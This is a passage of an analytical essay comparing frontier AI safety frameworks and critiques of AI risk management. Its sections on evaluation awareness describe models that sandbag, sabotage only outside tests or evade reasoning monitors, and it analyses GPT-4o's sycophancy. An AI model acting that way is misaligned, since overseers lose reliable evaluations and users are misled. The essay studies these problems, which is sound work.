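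Google tests a new frontier model before its first external release, not counting low-risk trials such as those with a few trusted testers. It tries to give the model the tools and computing power that a real attacker might give it. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. If a model reaches that threshold, Google assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. The plan usually includes security measures to stop anyone stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and deployment measures such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring how people use it. If the model reaches the critical level itself, Google also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

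If a model reaches none of the levels, Google considers its risk acceptable for further development and release. Google has other policies for other risks, but within the framework, a danger with no defined level can't delay a model's development or release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) works similarly. It sets two thresholds in each category it tracks. At "High", OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it releases the model, and at "Critical", it also needs them during development. The current version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, relies less on fixed safeguards. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that uses the available evidence to argue how dangerous its models are.

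| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Domains with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
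| Main evidence for a decision | Risk Report | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards | Capability assessment, plus a safety case at critical levels |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

"Misaligned" AI here means a system that pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

### A threshold that takes judgement

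Some of the thresholds depend on a great deal of interpretation, even though they sound like measurements. The clearest case is Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model meets this threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress also meets it, if automation is a plausible cause.

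Anthropic defines doubling the pace of AI progress as making two years' normal progress in one. In its example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of AI grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the pace, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in one year. Making every researcher twice as productive might not be enough, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the results. Anthropic explained this in April 2026 after readers noticed that its earlier wording was ambiguous.

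No test produces that number. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, later used extensive non-public data to assess newer models in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

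On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

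Those two statements are compatible, and acting on a forecast makes sense when the evidence may arrive too late. METR's review is also better evidence of outside challenge than most banks or cities could show. Still, a reader could not have worked out from the policy's text alone when Anthropic would declare the threshold met.

### Whether to build the next model

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, contained something like a conditional no-go decision. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic split that commitment into plans it expects to carry out regardless of what its rivals do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" by itself.

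Anthropic reasons that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic does promise to delay if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It also reserves the right to pause in other circumstances.

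This is a serious argument, but it depends on a prediction about rivals that is hard to check and partly self-fulfilling. If every leading developer expects the others to continue, they all continue, and each then has evidence that it was right. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. He says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he also thinks development should slow down now and proposes laws that would limit its speed. Such laws would weaken the argument from competition because they would bind rivals as well.

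The developers have been more willing to restrict release. Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public in September, as AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Two months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). These decisions presumably cost both companies sales. But a developer can withhold a model from customers and still use it internally, including to build the next one.

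Anthropic comes closest to a go/no-go question in its Risk Reports, where it must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge the answer. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. This rule adds scrutiny where the company has the most convenient excuse for going ahead, but it leaves the decision with people inside Anthropic or close to it.

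### Choosing which dangers to track

Each developer also decides which risks to set thresholds for. OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from its list. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

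OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit the criteria. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the company's previous framework had defined a critical level at which a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. Such a model would surely be dangerous, even if society also has a part in responding to it. Google, by contrast, has a critical level for harmful manipulation, though it labels the level exploratory.

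The lists also differ on cyberattacks and autonomy. OpenAI and Google have thresholds for cyberattacks, whereas Anthropic's table of thresholds has none, although its Risk Reports can cover additional threats. Cohere, a smaller developer, excludes autonomy and self-replication because it considers the methods used to study them immature. That is a weak reason to exclude a risk, because poor evidence about it doesn't show that it is small.

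OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable has a similar drawback. A company can hardly set a threshold for something it can't measure, but the rule favours dangers that are easy to test. OpenAI partly makes up for this with what The Decoder describes as research categories, which cover less understood threats that the company is still developing threat models and tests for.

### What an outside assessment found

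Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks in an assessment published in December 2025. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that the company didn't mention the matter. Firm commitments earned more than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two more checked it for consistency.

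| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The bottom row is most useful to a company that thinks the standard is too high. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored three times the median.

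The twelve companies' scores were among their lowest for commitments to look for unknown risks, with none above 10% and most at 0%. Amazon and G42 indicated that adversarial testing might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process meant to discover dangers outside its existing categories. In its newer framework, Google commits to keep assessing whether other domains deserve attention. This is an improvement if Google follows through, but it gives little detail about how it will search.

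Most companies gave no reason for leaving a risk out of their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues also found few people in a position to object to such omissions. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Bank supervisors, by contrast, expect "effective challenge", which is critical review by objective, informed people.

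The assessors acknowledge that their scores have limits. They graded companies' written frameworks rather than their practices, so a developer with good private practices and a vague document would score badly. They also couldn't tell whether a threshold was set at a sensible level. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The assessment covered Anthropic's policy from May 2025, before the company introduced Risk Reports and gave up its unconditional promise to pause. The Risk Reports would probably raise its score, and giving up the promise might lower it.

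### Capability in place of risk

Even a well-chosen capability threshold describes only what a model can do, which Ziosi and colleagues call a proxy for risk. They compare frontier AI with US aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The aviation standard specifies both a type of harm and its likelihood.

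The actual danger also depends on who wants to misuse the model, what else they need and how well other defences work. Two models equally capable in chemistry could pose very different risks if one developer checks its customers and the other lets anyone download the weights. Ziosi and colleagues argue that safeguards become harder to justify and calibrate when a company doesn't tie them to specific accidents or harms. They also consider capability thresholds poorly suited to dangers that a model's performance doesn't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

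Their discussion of risk planning raises a second problem. Many developers judge "marginal risk", meaning how much danger a model adds to a baseline such as a world without AI, the company's previous model or a competitor's product. If the baseline keeps rising, the total danger can grow without any single release seeming to add much. For example, if every company allows its next model to be 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, the risk more than doubles after eight such releases (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14).

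Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all leave some room for judging a model's risk relative to other developers' models. Google may count it in a model's favour if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI may adjust its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, although The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that it may do so only if overall risk doesn't increase. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even when its own contribution to them is small. Anthropic's promise is the best safeguard of the three because it lets readers see the total risk.

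### When a model recognises a test

All of these decisions depend on tests, and a test is informative only if a model behaves in it roughly as it would elsewhere. It may not do so if it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call "evaluation awareness". The model may then behave better than usual in a test of its conduct, or deliberately underperform in a test of its abilities, which they call "sandbagging".

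OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the report released with the model, described more signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to excerpts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

A model that recognises tests can appear safer than it is. Suppose a model sabotages its work in 2% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 900 of 1,000 tests, it will misbehave in about two of the remaining 100, so the developer will measure a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. If the next version recognises every test, the measured rate will fall to zero even though the model's behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

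If a model behaves differently when it detects a likely test, its test results lack construct validity, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. A developer could make its tests more realistic, monitor the model in real use, or examine the model's internal workings for signs that it has detected a likely test. These measures can help, but none fully restores the assumption that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

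Anthropic and Google face the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The developers are open about the problem but haven't settled how much doubt it should cast on a reassuring result.

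The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting the development of more capable AI, thinks considerable doubt should remain when tests find no dangerous ability in a model. Two of its researchers, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A model that explains how to make a toxin has that ability, but if a model fails to explain it, the testers may have asked badly or the model may have held back. On this view, a framework that treats "below the threshold" as a finding implies more confidence than the evidence supports.

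As a remedy, Barnett and Thiergart proposed in a companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), that developers be required to state the assumptions behind their evaluations and to stop development if they can't justify them. Such assumptions include that the developers have considered all the important threats and that their test tasks are good proxies for dangerous ones. Applied strictly, the proposal would probably halt every frontier project, an outcome MIRI would object to less than anyone else would. But a developer that rejects the requirement to justify its assumptions or stop could still adopt the requirement to state them. That alone would be a much stronger rule about assumptions than anything in NIST's framework.

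### User approval as a training target

The frameworks focus on what a model could do if someone misused it or if it had the wrong goals. They cover much less of the ordinary choice of what to reward during training, which is the closest the developer of a general-purpose model comes to choosing a target variable.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the failure in a post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

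In this kind of training, a model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce high-scoring answers. OpenAI had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believed that several changes, including this one, had each looked beneficial individually but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

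Adding user ratings to the training signal can make training favour flattery over honesty. In a hypothetical case, someone asks ChatGPT about a risky plan to quit their job. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the honest answer. If the two count equally, the honest answer averages 0.6 and the flattering one 0.7, so training favours flattery. The flattering answer scores higher whenever user ratings make up more than 37.5% of the total weight.

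OpenAI used the thumbs-up as a proxy for whether an answer had helped, but users can only report whether they liked it at the time. The proxy is tempting because users usually like answers that help them, but it fails when the truth is unwelcome.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no cause for alarm, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. But the trial measured approval, as the training signal had, so it had the same weakness. None of OpenAI's release tests specifically evaluated sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the evaluation and trial results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

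Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when the evidence is qualitative. It planned to add evaluations for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try updates early. It also acknowledged that people had started to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before, a shift that left an unrevised assumption about use out of date.

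OpenAI had published its revised Preparedness Framework ten days before the update. Flattery fell outside all three tracked categories, so the framework gave no reason to stop the release. The old persuasion category probably wouldn't have covered it either, since the model was mainly agreeing with people rather than changing their minds. After users complained, the company fixed the problem through its ordinary release process.

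### The developers' case

Developers can fairly reply that questions suited to a hospital or a bank don't suit them. An organisation can ask whether a cost prediction serves the purpose of finding sick patients. The purpose of a general-purpose model would have to be something like "helping people with a wide range of tasks", which rules out almost nothing, so a reviewer has little to test. Ziosi and colleagues note that standards emphasise intended use, but that assessing frontier AI also means anticipating unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and that methods for doing this are still immature. Developers can more easily decide in advance that no model should help build a weapon than decide what every customer should use it for.

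This is a good reason for starting from capabilities, but it doesn't excuse a developer from explaining the choices it makes. OpenAI couldn't foresee every conversation in which ChatGPT would flatter someone, but it chose to reward user approval and could have asked beforehand when what users approve of would differ from what benefits them. Developers also write detailed specifications of how their models should behave, so they have something more precise than "helpfulness" to test against.

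Developers also argue that thresholds direct effort to the gravest harms. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most", and Google DeepMind (2025) says its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity. Expert testers are scarce, and a company can withdraw a chatbot that flatters users within days but can't undo an epidemic. Anthropic adds that its policy is only part of its safety work, and that its usage rules and research on societal effects deal with other concerns. But the framework sets no thresholds for those concerns, so outsiders have less to hold the company to.

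The developers revise these documents often, which may be the strongest point in their favour. Anthropic lists nine versions since September 2023, and Google has published four editions in 23 months. Some of the changes respond directly to weaknesses in earlier versions. Google's latest edition adds a lower tier of thresholds for harms that are significant but not severe, and Anthropic has given its trust a veto over the choice of external reviewers. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges Google's update an improvement overall but criticises its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement.

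Companies can rewrite the thresholds they have to meet. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

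## What critics say the frameworks miss, and how defenders answer

Under most of the frameworks and procedures covered so far, CarCorp would have had to write something about why it was sorting people by credit score. They differ more in who could have disputed its reasons and what would have happened next.

| Framework or procedure | What does it ask about framing? | Who answers? | Who may challenge the answer? | What follows from a bad answer? |
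|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and Playbook | Purpose and assumptions; proxies and non-AI options in optional advice | A team the organisation picks | Independent assessors, if the organisation uses them | It informs a go/no-go decision |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Intended purpose and effects on people, but not the choice of target | Staff the organisation assigns | An auditor, on process | Managers may accept the remaining risk |
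| IEEE 7000 | Which values the system should serve | Stakeholders, a value expert and executives | Stakeholders, including critics | Leaders consider dropping the product |
| Microsoft's 2022 standard | Whether the system solves its problem, and what its outputs represent | The product team | Internal reviewers, who can withhold approval | The team fixes the gap, stops advertising the use or ends the system |
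| Situate AI Guidebook | Whether the problem exists and technology could help | Agency staff in a workshop | The same staff, then the public | A published recommendation that doesn't bind the agency |
| US bank guidance | Key assumptions, but not the business goal | The model's developers | Independent validators with standing to get changes | Rejection (2011), or possible adjustment (2026) |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Which dangerous abilities to test for | The developer | Internal officers and some outside reviewers | More safeguards or a delayed release |

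In every row, the organisation's own leaders normally make the final decision. Bank supervisors came closest to changing that with effective challenge, but validators still work for the bank. Critics object to this arrangement and to several assumptions behind it. Most were writing about AI policy or fairness research, not these documents, so some of their points apply better than others.

### Writing an assumption down without examining it

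An employer can write "sales figures show who is good at the job" in a risk register and then train the model without examining that assumption. To examine it, someone would have to compare sales with other evidence and decide beforehand what result would make the employer choose another target.

The criticism that frameworks accept the written record as enough has two premises: that people rarely question what they take as given, and that people who want a project to go ahead are poor judges of its assumptions. Interviews by Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues support the first premise.

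An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, supports the second premise. It objects that AI governance frameworks generally leave risk management to the companies that develop and deploy systems. The essay draws on work by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who think good oversight takes independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to do the work. Companies have the capacity and much of the expertise, but they aren't independent and seldom represent anyone without an economic stake in the product.

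The essay also cites Kenneth Bamberger's argument that the routines that make a company efficient can filter out the risk information regulators want it to notice. Something similar happened at CarCorp, where people had stopped discussing the missing dealer data by the time the classifier failed. The twelve frontier developers' very low scores for seeking out unknown risks suggest that they have a similar weakness.

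Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, defend leaving much of this work to companies. They consider fixed rules, or "guardrails", unrealistic for AI because the technology is too varied, as the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025) explains. They prefer management-based regulation, in which a regulator makes each company study its own risks and plan how to control them.

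Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, add that rules about general processes may last longer than rules about particular technologies. For example, the EU drafted its AI Act before the most prominent developments in generative AI. Most of these researchers worked at Google, which has an interest in flexible rules, but the example is fair.

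These are good reasons to have companies do the first analysis. CarCorp's staff knew what dealers bought, and an outsider might have needed months to learn it. The argument is weaker as a defence of voluntary frameworks. Coglianese and Crum stress that a leash protects other people only while someone holds it firmly. A regulator can provide that control, but an organisation that adopts NIST's framework by choice is supervising itself.

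The Knight essay agrees that companies' expertise is necessary, so the disagreement is about who else takes part. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict answer, Zero Trust AI Governance, proposed by three US advocacy groups. Companies would have to show that they meet requirements throughout development, and give independent auditors full access to their data and software interfaces. US federal agencies have a milder rule for their own systems, which, according to the Knight essay, recommends that the people who test a system be different from those who develop or deploy it.

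Outside review can be expensive. The essay cites an estimate that public audits of advanced models could take hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU. A hospital could run a useful check for far less by asking a nurse and a patient from outside the project whether cost should be used to measure need, and requiring the project team to respond before training begins.

### Testing the tool apart from its setting

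An independent reviewer can still miss a problem by looking only at the model. Selbst, boyd and colleagues argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that fairness is a property of a whole process, such as hiring or bail, not of the software inside it. They were criticizing research on fair machine learning, but their argument applies equally to a risk framework's tests.

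"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes three ways to draw a boundary around a system. The "algorithmic frame" contains only the model, and a tester compares its outputs with labels already chosen. The "data frame" also includes the choice of inputs and labels. The "sociotechnical frame" adds the people and institutions that act on the output. For a medical algorithm that predicts patients' costs, checking the accuracy of its forecasts requires only the algorithmic frame. Asking whether cost is a good label requires the data frame, and finding out whether doctors correct the score requires the sociotechnical frame.

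Suppose a court uses a tool that recommends detaining 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, and its developer guarantees equal treatment on that basis. Judges follow every recommendation for one group but release five of every 20 people flagged in the other. The court now detains 20% of one group and 15% of the other, although the tool works as promised.

Selbst and colleagues call the mistake of leaving out the judge the "framing trap". They describe four more:

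- **Portability trap:** People move a tool to a setting it doesn't suit. Hospitals did this when they used a cost forecast, which suits an insurer setting prices, to find sick patients.
- **Formalism trap:** People reduce fairness to a formula, although it also depends on procedure and context. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, while firing the same person for theft may be legal, and a test of outcomes can't tell the two apart.
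- **Ripple effect trap:** People overlook how a tool changes the behaviour and values around it. Judges have at least seven reasons to punish, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a score for dangerousness may lead them to give more weight to locking people up.
- **Solutionism trap:** People fail to consider that the best answer may involve no technology.

Amsterdam avoided some of these traps by testing Smart Check in a live pilot, but the city had started with a model and then considered the context around it. Selbst and colleagues warn that people who work in this order never get the chance to ask whether they should build the technology at all, which was the question the Participation Council raised.

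Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that trying to include every social influence on a system would be "an overwhelming and impossible task". They suggest drawing the system's boundary around at least one social element as well as one technical element, which a framework could reasonably require. For a hospital, the social element might be the doctor who reads the system's score, or a patient's journey to the clinic.

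Defenders can also say that some texts already cover more than the model. The Knight essay credits NIST's 2023 framework with considering systems in their social setting, and criticizes the agency's later work for focusing on technical issues. But the parts of the framework that deal with context are optional.

### Assuming that the system works

Weighing a system's benefits against its risks makes sense only if the system has benefits. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that companies, policymakers and even critics tend to assume that AI products work as advertised. The debate then moves on to fairness or transparency before anyone has shown that the product works.

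One of their examples is the auditing of hiring tools. Auditors concentrate on the US "four-fifths rule", under which no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's rate, and rarely mention whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would normally satisfy the rule, given enough applicants, but would be useless to the employer.

Raji and colleagues used a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies to show that failure is common enough to matter. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm, and sorted the causes into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims. The cases show many ways AI systems can fail, but a collection of incidents can't establish how often they do.

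In a British case, the testing company ETS used voice recognition in 2015 to find people who had sent someone else to take their English exam. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check this but began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those rates applied to the tests marked invalid, about 340 to 10,200 of those results were wrong. The Home Office needed to know which estimate was closer to the truth before it weighed catching cheats against harming honest students.

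Impossible tasks are the most relevant to problem framing. Raji and colleagues consider some tasks impossible in concept, such as judging from a face whether someone is a criminal. They consider others impossible in practice because the data doesn't exist. Police have no accurate record of every crime, for example, so software that forecasts crime learns from reports and arrests instead.

AI has become far more capable since 2022, and the paper's remarks about the limits of language models are out of date. Its point about missing data still holds, because a better model doesn't supply the missing records. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprints the same taxonomy in its discussion of general-purpose AI. It adds that representative tests of these systems are hard to design, so it is difficult to say definitively what they can do.

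Several texts don't assume that AI systems work. Raji and colleagues themselves exempt US guidelines on AI in medical devices and the draft EU AI Act from their criticism. Microsoft requires evidence for each intended use, and bank validators examine a model's design. Raji and colleagues also criticised NIST, but the agency had not yet finished its framework, which treats validity for a specific use as something to test. The criticism applies better to ISO/IEC 42001, because its auditors check an organisation's processes rather than how well its AI systems perform.

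Critics have a harder time defining what it means for a product to work. Raji and colleagues consider several definitions and find problems with each. A product can meet its maker's specification without solving the customer's problem, as happened with Impact Pro. Calling that a failure requires saying what the product was for, so judging whether a product works depends on how the problem was framed.

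Regulators can act on this criticism under existing law, which gives it an advantage over the others. The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) argues that general rules on whether AI systems are functional and valid could keep impossible ones off the market without a law that names them.

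### Making decisions by predicting a person's future

Other critics object to a whole type of task, even when the model performs well by the usual measures. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define predictive optimization as the use of machine learning to predict a person's future, where the prediction determines how an organisation treats that person. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight that had serious consequences, wide use and enough documentation to study. These include Impact Pro and COMPAS, a tool that courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again or miss a hearing.

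Developers of these tools typically promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues identify seven recurring flaws that undercut those promises.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student is likely to drop out because of a move to another city, so extra support won't help |
| The target differs from what matters | Arrests stand in for crime |
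| The training data doesn't match the setting | Some courts use a tool trained on data with over ten times their own rate of violent reoffending |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two inputs does about as well as COMPAS, which had 137 |
| Technical fixes can't remove unequal performance | If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score can't give them equal false positive rates |
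| People can't contest decisions properly | Explanations and appeals use up the time the tool was meant to save |
| People adapt to the score | A proposed kidney score would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age |

Wang and colleagues checked the eight tools for the seven flaws and reported some evidence in each of the 56 combinations. The evidence was concrete in 22 of them. In the rest it was partial or circumstantial, such as a study of a similar tool or the researchers' own analysis. They plausibly blame many of the gaps on developers' secrecy, but the evidence that every tool has every flaw is still weaker than a table with every cell filled suggests.

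Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify such a tool before anyone uses it, and they provide 27 questions for the purpose. In their 2023 draft, they called the whole category "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they wrote instead that its problems "cause it to fail on its own terms".

The main argument for prediction is that the alternatives are also bad. Written rules are often crude, and interest groups can shape them. Human judgement is slow, inconsistent and biased, as Amsterdam found when it measured its own caseworkers. Wang and colleagues present this argument fairly and accept part of it, allowing that a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting the system down, either leaves the flaws in place or causes other serious harm.

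Wang and colleagues are less persuaded by the economist's argument that some decisions need only a forecast. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know if it will rain, because carrying one doesn't change the weather. Wang and colleagues say they found no social problem like this. A place in a care programme changes how ill a patient becomes, so a hospital needs to know whom the programme would help most, and that may not be the sickest person.

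The claim that redesign can't fix the flaws seems too strong when the flaw is a mismatched target. Obermeyer and colleagues closed most of one measured gap in illness by changing what Impact Pro's model predicted. But the improved model still didn't predict who would benefit from the programme, so it kept the first flaw in the table.

The definition also leaves out two systems that seem to belong, because neither predicted a future event. CarCorp tried to infer people's current credit scores, and Smart Check learned from investigators' past judgements. The Participation Council's complaint that Smart Check was disproportionate would have applied whether or not it predicted a future event. A framework limited to predictions about the future would not have covered either project.

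Wang and colleagues object less when a travel agency uses such predictions to identify who might want a holiday, because the stakes are low. They are most demanding when a tool imposes a burden, such as detention, on people who can't go elsewhere.

They also suggest alternatives, including clear eligibility rules and partial lotteries. For example, a hospital with 100 places and 300 patients who each have at least four chronic conditions could draw names, giving each patient a one-in-three chance. Some places would go to people who gain little from them, but patients who can easily reach a clinic would no longer have an advantage over the others in the draw.

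Later research includes proposals for improving predictive systems as well as arguments for rejecting them. The working paper *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) criticises the focus on isolated prediction tasks and proposes designing and evaluating systems around the interventions they lead to. A hospital that took this approach would evaluate whether its programme made patients healthier, and would treat the accuracy of its predictive scores as one part of that evaluation.

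### Treating harm as a risk to manage

In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023) questions risk management itself, arguing that treating harm as a risk typically assumes that people will adopt the technology and that the remaining job is to make it safe enough to use. Organisations find and fix faults but seldom consider not using the technology.

Kaminski adds that risk management works best on harms people can measure, so it works better for a wrong dose of medicine than for a loss of dignity. Technical language can also hide a policy choice. US regulators used a factor of 100 to turn animal studies of carcinogens into limits for people, and that number was partly a judgement about how much caution was appropriate. Smart Check's cutoff was a similar choice because it determined how many people the city would investigate, even though it looked like a technical setting.

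Kaminski's own examples show that risk rules don't have to assume a technology will be adopted. US regulators keep a new medicine or nuclear reactor out of use until they consider it safe enough. When nobody has good evidence either way, the medicine stays off the market, but a company that follows NIST's framework can build its model unless someone decides to stop it.

Frontier developers have also tended to let model development go ahead. Narayanan and colleagues note that in 2023 OpenAI made decisions about deployment rather than training. OpenAI's current framework applies to development only at the highest threshold.

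NIST can reply that a standards body has no mandate to choose society's goals. Kaminski notes that the agency acknowledges that setting risk thresholds isn't its role. Deciding whether cities should profile welfare applicants, for example, is a job for elected councils and parliaments. This is a strong defence of not ruling on particular goals but, as with ISO/IEC 42001, a weaker one of not asking organisations for their reasons. NIST could also expect organisations to show that someone with the authority to approve their goals had done so.

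A standards body could also refer to goals that governments have already agreed to. Allison-Hope and colleagues recommend using international human rights to identify risks. An employer can't rewrite the right to non-discrimination to suit a product, as it could its own AI principles. NIST's framework did not refer to the main United Nations and OECD guidance on business and human rights. The US State Department published a supplement in 2024 that did, but has since archived it. Human rights wouldn't settle every question of framing. The right to health gives a hospital a reason to care about the patients it overlooks, but it doesn't determine which of them should get the last available place.

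### What early review costs

Every extra question takes time, and a review can stop a good system as well as a bad one. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?*, from the American think tank AEI, warns that regulation may delay the benefits of AI without making anyone safer, and may give the public a false sense of security. It shares Kaminski's view that risk management presumes known and measurable harms, but its concern is the benefits people lose, whereas Kaminski is concerned about the harms this leaves out.

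How much delay is worthwhile depends on how often reviews catch a bad tool. Suppose a group of hospitals reviews ten tools, and each review takes a month. Nine of the tools are good, and each would help 100 patients a month, so patients would go without 900 patient-months of help during the reviews. The tenth would wrongly pass over 100 patients a month for three years, or 3,600 patient-months. If a month without help is equally bad in both cases, the reviews are worth the delay when their chance of catching the bad tool is more than one in four. A less harmful tool, or one the hospitals could quickly correct, would justify less delay.

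This favours short reviews for most systems and longer ones where mistakes would be serious and hard to notice. The telemedicine start-up's hundreds of possible benefits and harms would be too many for most projects, but asking which other targets a team rejected, and why, might take an afternoon.

Another drawback of public review, Kaminski points out, is that organisations may manage risk less effectively if they know they will have to show their work. A data scientist might not write down a doubt about a target if a journalist could read it the following month. Agencies that publish reports under the Situate AI Guidebook would have to find out whether staff still speak freely. An agency could reduce the problem by publishing objections without names.

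### Do frameworks change early decisions?

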